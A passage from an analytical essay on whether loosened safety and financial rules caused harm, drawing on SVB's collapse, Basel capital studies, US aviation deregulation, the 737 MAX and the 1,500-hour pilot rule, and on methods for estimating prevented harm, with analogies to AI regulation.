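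| Minimum capital relative to total exposures | Met |
| Yearly stress test by the Fed | First test in 2020 instead of 2024; result unknown |

The liquidity ratio is the best evidence that loosening the rules mattered. To meet it, SVB would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets in December 2022 and $14 billion more in February 2023. The shortfall would have been largest in September 2022, at 27%. SVB would also have had to publish the ratio every quarter, so depositors could have seen the problem well before March 2023.

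But $14 billion would have covered only about a tenth of a run of more than $140 billion. FedFin (2023), a consultancy, adds that the ratio would not have reached the high-risk range, because the formula treats uninsured deposits as more stable than they proved to be. The old rules could have saved SVB only by making it change course earlier.

The capital rule would have been a weaker warning. A ratio of 10.4% was still well above the 7% that SVB needed. The old rule also excluded losses on bonds that a bank planned to hold to maturity. SVB had lost about $15 billion on those bonds, more than the $13.7 billion of common equity counted in its 12.1% ratio. The Fed's stress tests might have missed the danger too, because their recession scenarios in those years assumed low interest rates. But SVB would also have had to run its own tests, which might have included a rise in rates.

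The comparison assumes that SVB would have behaved the same way under the old rules. The full liquidity ratio would have applied because the bank had more than $10 billion in foreign exposures, not because of its size. The Fed accepts that SVB might have kept those exposures lower to avoid the rule.

Late start dates mattered as well as loose rules. SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024. A phase-in period that suits a bank growing by 5% a year can leave a bank that triples in size in two years untested for its whole risky period. The same could happen to AI developers whose models improve faster than their duties take effect.

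### Pressure on supervisors

Staff also repeatedly told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one, though no written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. They later spent more than seven months drafting another agreement, on the bank's risk management, but SVB failed before they delivered it.

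British fire safety officials gave the Grenfell Tower Inquiry a similar account of how a deregulation policy had affected them. In both cases the evidence comes largely from officials who had reason to blame a policy set by their superiors. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review, had helped design the 2010 law and was judging his predecessor's decisions. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, on the specialist blog bankregblog, calls the conclusions about supervision the most interesting in the review and also the "most nebulous".

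Scheduled supervision hours at SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew quickly, though the pandemic explains part of the fall.

### Who or what caused the failure

Better Markets (2023), which campaigns for stricter financial rules, blames deregulation for the collapse. Among other things, it argues that weakening the Volcker rule, which limits banks' speculative investments, had let SVB sell its protection against rising interest rates. The Fed looked at how the rule had applied to SVB and found it less relevant to the failure.

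Others mostly blame the bank's managers, and the Fed's findings support that view. SVB had broken its internal limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with one breach by changing the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay, and over the same period they removed hedges that would have paid out when rates rose. Their bonuses depended on short-term profits. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the duty to manage risk still applied to SVB after 2018, yet the bank reportedly had no permanent chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023.

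Supervisors had powers they did not use. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, which broke a rule then in force. The Fed's review concluded that supervisors should have demanded immediate action, but they treated the shortfall as an operational matter. In three yearly examinations starting in 2020, they also noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. Federal Reserve supervisors had made 54 findings since 2019, including this one, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. An earlier Congressional Research Service report (2023) describes an argument that ordinary standards for all banks were more likely to catch SVB's problems than the special rules for large ones.

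This is a serious objection to the claim that the old rules would have saved SVB, because supervisors who did not act on one failed liquidity test might not have acted on a second. But they were working under the policy that the review criticises, so their inaction is not an entirely separate cause. Published ratios would also have reached investors and depositors, who could have acted without waiting for supervisors.

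The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* criticizes the Fed for blaming the 2018 reform instead of inflation and its own interest-rate increases. Most banks of SVB's size survived both the looser rules and the higher rates, so neither can fully explain SVB's failure.

RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Fed's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The loosening removed one clear early warning and delayed closer supervision. This probably made the failure more likely, but one bank isn't enough evidence to estimate by how much.

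### The price of a banking crisis

One failure is a poor basis for setting capital rules, so regulators have pooled many. The method is set out in the Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), a study by an international group of bank regulators. It multiplies the fall in the yearly chance of a crisis by the output that a crisis costs. The median estimate across comparable studies was that a crisis costs 63% of one year's output, spread over many years. Cutting the yearly chance by one percentage point is therefore worth:

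0.01 × 63% = 0.63% of output a year

In the study's models, raising the average capital ratio from 7% to 8% cuts the yearly chance of a crisis from 4.6% to 3.0%. Each extra percentage point of capital lowers yearly output by about 0.09%, because banks charge more for loans and people borrow and invest less. The table compares three such increases under three estimates of the cost of a crisis. The last three columns show the net gain as a percentage of yearly output.

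| Rise in capital ratio | Fall in yearly crisis risk | If a crisis costs 19% | If it costs 63% | If it costs 158% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 1.6 points | +0.20 | +0.87 | +2.32 |
| 10% to 11% | 0.4 points | −0.02 | +0.16 | +0.53 |
| 14% to 15% | 0.1 points | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.06 |

The benefits of the first step exceed its costs under all three estimates. It would break even if a crisis cost only about 6% of a year's output, whereas the last step would break even only if a crisis cost around 90%. The study is therefore strong evidence that banks had too little capital before 2010, but it doesn't firmly establish how much is enough. In its figures, the best ratio is 10% if a crisis costs 19% of output, 13% if it costs 63%, and at least 15% if it costs 158%.

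The three estimates differ mainly in how long the damage lasts. The lowest assumes that the economy eventually catches up. The highest assumes that output stays 7.5% lower for ever. To add up endless future losses, the Basel Committee counted each year for 5% less than the one before:

7.5% ÷ (1 − 1/1.05) ≈ 158%

One of the studies the Committee reviewed used a discount rate of 2.5%, at which the same loss would be about 308%. The Committee gave the highest estimate less weight because a decades-long slowdown may have other causes and may even have helped cause the crisis.

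Other assumptions matter less for the first step. If capital were only half as effective at preventing crises, the gain at a 63% cost would drop from 0.87% to 0.39%. In the Committee's 13 economic models, a point of capital costs between 0.02% and 0.35% of output. If the highest figure is right and a crisis costs only 19%, even the first step costs more than it saves. The Committee's central estimate of the cost is probably too high, because it assumes that banks pass all their costs on to borrowers and that investors accept no lower return from a safer bank. But risky lending could move to firms outside the rules, which would reduce the benefit.

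Regulators could do this calculation because they had past crises to study. Two lists of banking crises in the Committee's member countries since 1985 contain 24 and 34 cases, and statisticians had measured economic output before and after each one. Nobody has such a list for AI catastrophes, but someone reviewing a duty to test AI models could still publish a similar table of several guesses and see whether the decision depends on which guess is right.

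### Looser rules in calm years

Governments tend to tighten financial rules after a crisis and loosen them as the memory fades. Congress separated ordinary banking from investment banking in 1933, during the Depression, and removed most of the barrier in 1999. It passed strict rules after the crisis of 2007–09 and relaxed them in 2018. Research across many countries finds that deregulation often comes before a financial crisis and stricter rules often follow one. The Basel Committee found only one period without banking crises, a time of very heavy financial regulation that lasted from the end of the Second World War until the 1970s or 1980s.

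Even so, not every relaxation is a mistake. Economies grew unusually fast after the war, which helped borrowers repay. A boom can encourage both deregulation and reckless lending without either causing the other. Legislators who write rules in a panic may also write some that deserve repeal. But if reviews tend to come long after the last crisis, reviewers will tend to underestimate the danger.

In July 2023, after SVB failed, US regulators proposed raising capital requirements for the largest banks by 19%, partly to carry out a 2017 international agreement. Banks campaigned against the plan, and it never took effect. In March 2026 the regulators instead proposed cutting the requirements by 4.8%, Roland (2026) reported in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* puts the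 proposed cut for smaller banks at 7.8%. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, expected a final vote in December, according to Schroeder (2026) in *Bowman*.

The ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) describes the package as an effort to boost lending. In the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the regulators argue that the past decade has shown they can improve parts of the rules "without reducing safety and soundness". They add that banks would still have much more capital than before the 2007–09 crisis. But that decade included three of the four largest bank failures in American history, all in 2023. In the regulators' favour, none of the three was among the giant banks that would get the 4.8% cut. The calm that followed is weaker evidence for their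 case, because the government had protected every depositor at two of the failed banks, including SVB.

One proposal in the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) responds directly to SVB's failure. Banks with $100–700 billion in assets would again have to count unrealised losses against their capital, phased in over five years. The proposal would still exclude losses on bonds that banks plan to keep until they mature, where SVB had its largest losses. Even with this change, capital requirements for these banks would fall by 5.3% overall, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

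The Fed has also changed its stress tests. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the largest banks lost less capital in the test than in any year since 2020. A good result can mean that the banks are strong, perhaps because of the rules, or that the imaginary recession was mild. In September the Fed voted 6–1 to average results over two years and to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Comments may expose errors in the models, and averaging makes requirements steadier. But averaging halves the immediate effect of a bad result, a drawback when a bank deteriorates as fast as SVB did.

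Britain has moved the same way. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version of the 2017 agreement until 2027 to see what the United States would do. That December, its Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for banks' capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. It argued that some large banks had become less important to the system and that regulators now measured risk better. It also hoped that banks would lend more.

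The Basel figures give a rough idea of the risk from such cuts. A 4.8% cut to an 11% capital requirement lowers it by about half a percentage point. If the whole banking system reduced its capital from 11% to 10.5%, a $30 trillion economy would have an expected net loss of about $24 billion a year, assuming a crisis costs 63% of output, or a net gain of about $3 billion, assuming it costs 19%. In most years, though, people would see only the extra lending. The true figures could be quite different, because banks may hold more than the minimum and the 2010 study defined capital differently from today's rules.

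## Aviation: three relaxations and disputes with different lessons

Researchers can study changes to American aviation rules better than most other rule changes, because investigators examine every airline crash and airlines count their departures. Congress removed controls on fares and routes in 1978, and flying continued to get safer. In 2018 it gave manufacturers a larger role in approving their own aircraft, weeks before the first of two crashes that showed how badly that system could fail. People still disagree about Congress's 2010 decision to require more flying experience for co-pilots.

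### Cheaper fares and safer flights

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of fares and routes but left the safety rules in place, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to enforce them. Many people still feared for safety, because airlines competing on price might spend less on maintenance and training. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviews research that gives this fear some basis. Among 35 airlines, a profit margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year, and over 15% fewer fatal accidents.

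Yet safety improved overall. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the 1955–77 trend, although slightly above it from 1987 to 1990. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Two economists writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had expected deregulation to increase deaths but found no evidence that it did.

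Better aircraft might have hidden some damage from deregulation, so the trend alone doesn't show that it was harmless. Researchers therefore looked for the kinds of accident that cost-cutting would cause. If airlines had neglected maintenance, more accidents should have started with equipment failures. Instead, the rate of such accidents fell by 71% between the 1970s and the early 1980s, compared with 54% for all accidents. Accidents that started with pilot error fell at least as fast as the total. Another study, which tracked 42 jet engines, found that airlines sent them to the workshop less often after 1978, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

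Passengers on newly founded airlines faced a 1 in 870,000 risk of being killed per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, in one accident each, and three accidents are too few to be sure of the difference. Most studies that counted all accidents, fatal or not, found the new airlines no worse than established ones.

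In many small towns, commuter airlines with smaller planes replaced the jets. Commuter airlines had more than three times as many deaths per passenger boarding, but those that took over were mostly the larger, safer ones, and their flights made fewer stops. After adjusting for both, Rose estimates the risk at 0.87 deaths per million trips, compared with 0.60 on the jets they replaced and 1.9 to 2.3 for driving the same routes. Some people switched from driving to flying because flights had become more frequent, which made their trips safer.

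One study estimated that deregulation prevented 1,700 road deaths a year by attracting drivers onto planes. Rose finds this implausibly high, because it would mean most of the growth in air travel came from people giving up car trips. But even a fifth of that number would exceed the airline passenger deaths in any of the previous ten years.

The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety* is right that the "dire predictions" of 1978 did not come true. But fare controls could protect passengers only indirectly, by keeping airlines profitable enough to spend money on safety. The FAA's maintenance and training rules protected passengers directly and limited how much a struggling airline could save in those areas. In 1978 the FAA also tightened the rules for commuter airlines, whose passenger death rate then fell by more than half. The record therefore supports removing a rule whose safety benefit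 is a side effect if direct safety rules remain, but it does not support removing the direct rules too.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing selected some of its own employees to decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether a design met federal rules. These employees knew the aircraft better than any outsider, but Boeing paid and managed them, and rejecting a design could delay one of the company's most important products.

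The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) records.

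The committee's Democratic majority published its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an 18-month investigation. It named the conflict of interest in delegation as one of five main factors. Others included production pressure and concealment at Boeing. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported undue pressure. According to a passage quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which helped it avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

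Taking the work back from Boeing might not have been enough. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts. Other official inquiries differed on delegation. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly, and saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary judged the delegation system sound overall but recommended improvements.

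Congress had expanded delegation on 5 October 2018, about three weeks before the Lion Air crash. The law required the FAA to fully delegate every function in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. The FAA therefore had to justify keeping work for itself. This law can't have caused the faulty certification, which happened 19 months earlier.

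But Congress was extending a system that had already failed, and almost nobody knew it. Manufacturers complained that FAA reviews held up their work, and American airlines had not had a major crash since 2009. That record could not reveal a mistake in an aircraft that had been flying for little more than a year. The 2016 survey could have given legislators some warning, but it was in Boeing's files.

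After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came within five months.

Congress reversed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation, but the FAA must now approve each employee who does the delegated work, and managers who pressure those employees can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

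In August 2023, FAA officials still tried to hand Boeing the final safety inspections of finished aircraft despite continuing quality problems, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's questions in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). Under the EU's high-risk AI duties, makers of hiring software will assess their own products. A reviewer of those duties should ask whether the employees who do the assessments can fail a product without damaging their careers.

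### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, after its pilots reacted wrongly to a stall warning, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Congress responded in 2010 by requiring first officers (co-pilots) to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Regional airlines had often hired first officers with as few as 250 hours. The rule took effect in August 2013. Military pilots need only 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degree programs need 1,000 or 1,250.

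The main pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, credits the rule with saving lives. *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026), written for the union, reports that US airline accidents killed nearly 1,100 people in the 20 years before the law and that the death rate then fell by 99.8% up to 2024. The long run without a major crash ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

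Luck is unlikely to explain such a long run, so flying probably did become safer. Three of the four accidents that Perkinson says prompted the rule killed passengers, and all three happened between 2004 and 2009. If crashes like these had continued at a rate of three per decade, you would expect three or four between August 2013 and January 2025, and the chance of none would be about 3%.

It is much harder to show that the 1,500-hour rule was the reason. The quiet period began four and a half years before the rule took effect, although some airlines may have raised their standards early. The 2010 law also brought better pilot records, limits on duty hours, stall recovery training, and formal safety management systems. Many earlier deaths had nothing to do with a co-pilot's experience. In 1996 a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800, killing 230 people, and a cargo fire brought down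 ValuJet Flight 592, killing 110.

The FAA itself found almost no evidence for requiring first officers to have 1,500 flight hours. Its *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) lists 31 airline accidents over ten years that better-qualified pilots might have avoided. The first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours in only seven of them, and the FAA attributed those seven to problems that new training would address.

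| Part of the package | Cost | Safety benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's certificate for first officers, mostly the 1,500 hours | $6.4 billion | None identified |
| Reduced hours for some pilots | Saves $2.3 billion | None estimated |
| New training course and qualification on the specific aircraft | $313 million | $577 million |

The FAA adopted the 1,500-hour minimum anyway because the law required it to. Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites the agency's finding as evidence that the rule was never justified. Critics also point out that both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours when they crashed, but the Flight Safety Foundation notes that the first officer had fewer when the airline hired her. The FAA's analysis also provides some support for requiring experience. In the three accidents that the agency thought the package was most likely to have prevented, neither pilot met the new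 requirements for their job, and its analysts concluded that more experience would have made a difference.

A break-even calculation shows how much the disagreement depends on which deaths one counts. After the reductions for some pilots, the hours cost about $4.1 billion over 20 years, or $203 million a year. The FAA valued preventing a death at roughly $10 million:

$203 million ÷ $10 million ≈ 20 deaths a year

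The 31 airline accidents on the FAA's list and 27 at smaller operators killed 99 people in ten years, or about ten a year. Preventing all of those deaths would not have been enough to cover the cost of the required flight hours. The union's total is nearly 1,100 deaths, or about 55 a year, and preventing just over a third of them would have covered that cost. The FAA's list is the better guide because it leaves out accidents that better-qualified pilots could not have prevented.

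The Air Current, an aviation news service, doubts that anyone will ever find much evidence linking flight hours to accidents, because pilots' experience varies so much. But some useful comparisons don't require waiting for crashes. The FAA reports that the pilots who now qualify with reduced hours did best in airlines' initial training. Their courses may have been better or attracted better candidates, but either way total hours are a poor measure of skill. European airlines, which can hire first officers with a few hundred hours after more structured training, also have a strong safety record.

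Despite the FAA's own doubts, airlines that want an exception have to prove their case. In 2022 Republic Airways asked to hire graduates of its own academy at 750 hours, the minimum for military pilots. The FAA refused because the data did "not sufficiently support" the claim that the training was comparable, according to Michigan Public (2022). The burden of proof was on the airline because the 2010 law lets the FAA reduce the hours for a course only if the course improves safety more than flying the full hours would. The 2018 law on delegation put that burden on the regulator instead.

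Republic's chief executive at the time, Bryan Bedford, now runs the FAA. He had called the rule "arbitrary", according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Bryan Bedford, Nominee to Be Administrator, Federal Aviation Administration* (2025) records Senator Ted Cruz saying at the hearing that "mindless banner towing" was no way to train an airline pilot. Cantwell replied that deaths had fallen by 99% since the rule and other reforms. Skift's *Republic Airways CEO Bryan Bedford Confirmed to Lead FAA* reports that Bedford promised to base decisions on data but would not commit to keeping the rule, and that the Senate confirmed him by 53 votes to 43. In December 2025 he told senators, "I've been a supporter of 1,500 hours".

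Both the union and the airlines have money at stake. Average starting pay for regional first officers rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024, according to *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. One large airline told the GAO that it had withdrawn regional flights from 29 airports in 2022. The pilot shortage behind such cuts had several causes, including early retirements during the pandemic. To the extent that the rule contributed to the shortage, it led some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

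A 2024 law gave the FAA until November 2024 to set requirements for a standard training programme, run by airlines and others, for pilots seeking the reduced-hours certificate. The FAA had still not issued them by February 2026. Once the programme is running, the FAA could collect the missing evidence by tracking how the programme's graduates perform in simulator tests and on early flights compared with other new pilots.

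### Aviation rules under review in 2025 and 2026

The US Department of Transportation asked the public to help it identify existing rules, guidance and paperwork to change or repeal, according to one of the resulting clean-up rules (FAA, 2026). The Reason Foundation's *First look at the Trump administration's transportation regulatory agenda* reports that the department labelled 119 of its 133 newly announced rule-making projects deregulatory. One project would lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, which protects people from sonic booms, a harm they would notice without statistics.

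According to *FAA proposes Part 25 certification updates*, the FAA set a standard of "maintaining or improving the level of safety" for its proposal to simplify the certification of large aircraft. Designs that don't fit the current rules need individual exemptions, special conditions or a finding that they are equally safe. The FAA can therefore learn from its past decisions on these designs.

In July 2026 the FAA proposed that its limits on crews' working hours should override state laws on meal and rest breaks. The proposal relies on the 1978 Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments*. That Act concerns economic competition, but it may be used to remove rules that affect safety, since tired crews make more mistakes. Fatigue is hard to identify after a crash, so accident counts would be a poor measure of what the state breaks had prevented.

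The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has started a programme to remove unnecessary requirements, make the rest proportionate to risk and close gaps. EASA says this "is not about deregulation", according to Halldale's *EASA Launches Rules Simplification Programme*. It began surveying companies and regulators in October 2025 and planned to move from analysis to implementation in 2026. Speakers at its conference that November called complacency, caused by years of good safety results, the biggest risk to European aviation, but they also wanted simpler rules, experimentalaircraft.info's *Latest Regulatory News* reports. The two positions are compatible if simplification frees inspectors to concentrate on serious hazards.

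EASA also wants to simplify permits for common, low-risk drone flights, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA seeks industry feedback on simplifying authorisation rules for low risk operations*. The agency cites data on the permits national authorities have granted. These data show which flights officials considered safe, but not how many drones crashed. Such flights are frequent enough that EASA could count the crashes as well.

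Some manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot rest while the other flies alone at cruising altitude with more help from automation. Research for EASA, published in 2025, concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Supporters of the change had to show equal safety first, so they could not use thousands of uneventful two-pilot flights as proof that the second pilot was unnecessary.

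## Estimating harm that did not happen

Researchers can't count the accidents a rule prevented, but they can estimate them, often precisely enough for a reviewer to make a decision. Suppose a duty is worth its cost if it prevents at least ten deaths a year. Estimates ranging from 30 to 300 would justify the duty despite their spread, but if they ranged from 2 to 50, the reviewer would need better evidence. The width of the range depends largely on how researchers estimate what would have happened without the duty, and the most reliable method is random assignment.

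### Inspections by lottery

If a regulator picks workplaces to inspect at random, the inspected and uninspected ones should be alike on average in everything else, including the age of their machines and the attitude of their owners. If injuries then fall further at the inspected workplaces, by more than chance would explain, the inspections are the likely reason.

California's safety regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. Inspections lowered the injury rate by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or closed more often.

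The US Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, published under the same title, rates the study's evidence as only "moderate". The researchers knew which firms the regulator had drawn for inspection, but not which others had been in the draw. So they had to choose the comparison firms themselves, by industry, region and other characteristics, and may have included some that the regulator had drawn but never visited.

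A later study avoided this problem. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to decide which of some of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect, and researchers could follow all 13,251 in their sample, picked or not. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the work, reports that being picked reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The 3% also understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never visited about a fifth of the workplaces it had picked and visited 24% of the others within the next three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), by the same researchers, estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. Arnold Ventures estimates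 0.8 over four years, without correcting for the later visits to workplaces that were not picked.

An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency paid between $1,400 and $4,250 to prevent each serious injury, not counting what employers spent on fixing hazards. Both figures look low for preventing an injury that keeps someone off work, so a reviewer would not have to decide which is right. Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect, which would interest a reviewer who wants more safety for the same money.

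These lotteries measured the effect of inspections, not of the safety rules. Every workplace in the draw had to obey the same rules, and some owners may have repaired their machines because an inspector might come, so the comparison leaves out any harm that the rules prevented in both groups. It also needs many injuries to detect an effect. If one workplace in 10,000 had a disaster each year, the whole federal sample would have had about five disasters in four years, too few to show whether inspections prevented any.

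### Comparing changes in different places

Legislators rarely assign rules at random, but they often adopt a rule in one place and not in another. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the place without the rule from the change in the place with it. Suppose the region of North requires bakeries to put guards on their dough mixers and the region of South does not. The table shows injuries per 10,000 bakery workers.

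| Region | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, with guards | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| South, without guards | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Difference | | | −4 |

Injuries fell by ten in North and by six in South. A reviewer who looked only at North would credit the guards with preventing all ten, but South's decline suggests that six of those would have disappeared anyway, so the guards prevented four. In percentage terms, South's injuries fell by 10%, which suggests that North's would have fallen to 45 without the guards, so the guards prevented five. The figures don't show which estimate is right.

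Both versions assume that, without the guards, North would have followed the same trend as South. That assumption fails if North adopted the guards after an unusually bad year, because injuries would probably have fallen the next year anyway. It also fails if North's bakeries were replacing their old mixers at the same time. Researchers therefore check whether the two places had similar trends before the rule. Levine and colleagues used difference-in-differences on their matched Californian firms, and the Department of Labor trusts the result partly because injuries had moved in the same way in both groups before the inspections. Such a match is reassuring, but trends that have matched for years can still diverge for a reason nobody has noticed. The studies of minority turnout after preclearance ended made the same kind of comparison and still produced conflicting results.

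### Working backwards from the deaths that occurred

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has estimated how many people would have died if cars had stayed as they were in the 1950s. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, explains the method with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on collisions in cars with rigid steering columns, no air bags and no seat belts in use. Earlier NHTSA studies had found that steering columns that absorb energy reduce such deaths by 12.1%, that seat belts then reduce the remaining deaths by 42%, and that air bags reduce what is left by 25.3%:

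1,000 × (1 − 0.121) = 879

879 × (1 − 0.42) ≈ 510

510 × (1 − 0.253) ≈ 381

Kahane works backward from actual deaths. For every 381 belted drivers who died in such crashes in modern cars, the three features must have saved 619 others. Repeating this for each type of crash and each feature gives 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012.

The percentages mostly come from NHTSA's comparisons of cars built just before and just after a feature was added, so the result is much more credible than a simple before-and-after comparison. Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% over the period, but Kahane attributes only part of that to vehicle improvements, which cut the risk by 56%. All other changes, such as better roads, better medicine and a smaller share of young drivers, together cut the remaining risk by 57%.

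The method assumes that people would have driven the same way in more dangerous cars. Kahane estimates that 49,214 people would have died in cars and light trucks in 2012 without the improvements, instead of 21,696. With so many deaths, some people would have driven more slowly or driven less, and governments might have tried other remedies. In that case, the features saved fewer lives than the estimated total.

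The total also covers technologies whether or not a rule required them, including features that manufacturers fitted before they had to. Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved in 2012, and many people wore them only because of state laws. Between 1984 and 1988, when states began to require drivers to buckle up, the number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 to more than 11,000, mostly because more people wore belts that were already in their cars.

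Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, tried to separate what the federal standards achieved from what manufacturers did voluntarily. They attribute 63% of the benefits from 1968 to 2019, or $10.9 trillion, to the standards, which cost $586 billion. On these figures the standards would pass a cost-benefit review even without the other 37%. But NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the press release that accompanied the study, credits the standards with the full $17.3 trillion and with preventing more than 860,000 deaths. A reviewer should ask for the smaller figure, though it could be too low, since some manufacturers may have added a feature early because they expected a rule.

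### Simulating a world without the rule

The world has only one ozone layer, so researchers could not compare it with one that regulation had not protected. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a computer model of the atmosphere in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year, as if governments had never regulated them. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

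In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics also stays constant until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero within five years. Measurements there would have shown no problem for decades, so they would have been a poor guide to the danger.

The chemistry in the model is well established, because scientists have tested it in laboratories and against the real atmosphere. The assumption that production would have kept growing by 3% a year is weaker. At that rate production doubles about every 23 years, but at 1% it would take 70. Governments would also hardly have let two-thirds of the ozone layer disappear without acting. Without the Montreal Protocol, they would more likely have agreed on a later treaty, so the figures for 2065 probably exaggerate what the Protocol prevented.

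The Basel Committee also relied on models to estimate the crises that bank capital prevents, but its economists could check those models against dozens of past crises. Nobody has a tested model of how people would behave in an unregulated AI industry, so a simulation would mostly reflect its designers' assumptions.

### Asking experts for numbers

When there are no data and no trustworthy model, researchers can put precise questions to many experts and collect their probabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert saw a 0.3% yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic that kills 100,000. That rose to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, gained certain abilities, such as solving laboratory problems as well as a top team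 of virologists. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same study, the experts' estimates fell almost back to the starting level if developers added safeguards and companies that make DNA to order had to screen what customers asked for. Together, these measures would then prevent roughly this many deaths:

(1.5% − 0.3%) × 100,000 = 1,200 a year on average

The European Commission left out this kind of figure when it proposed to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties. But the figure does not show what the safeguards or the screening would achieve alone. It also depends entirely on the experts being roughly right about an event that none of them has seen, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts of extinction. The measures would still prevent 120 deaths a year if the experts exaggerated the added risk by a factor of 10, but only about one if they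 exaggerated it by a factor of 1,000.

### A laboratory trial of AI help

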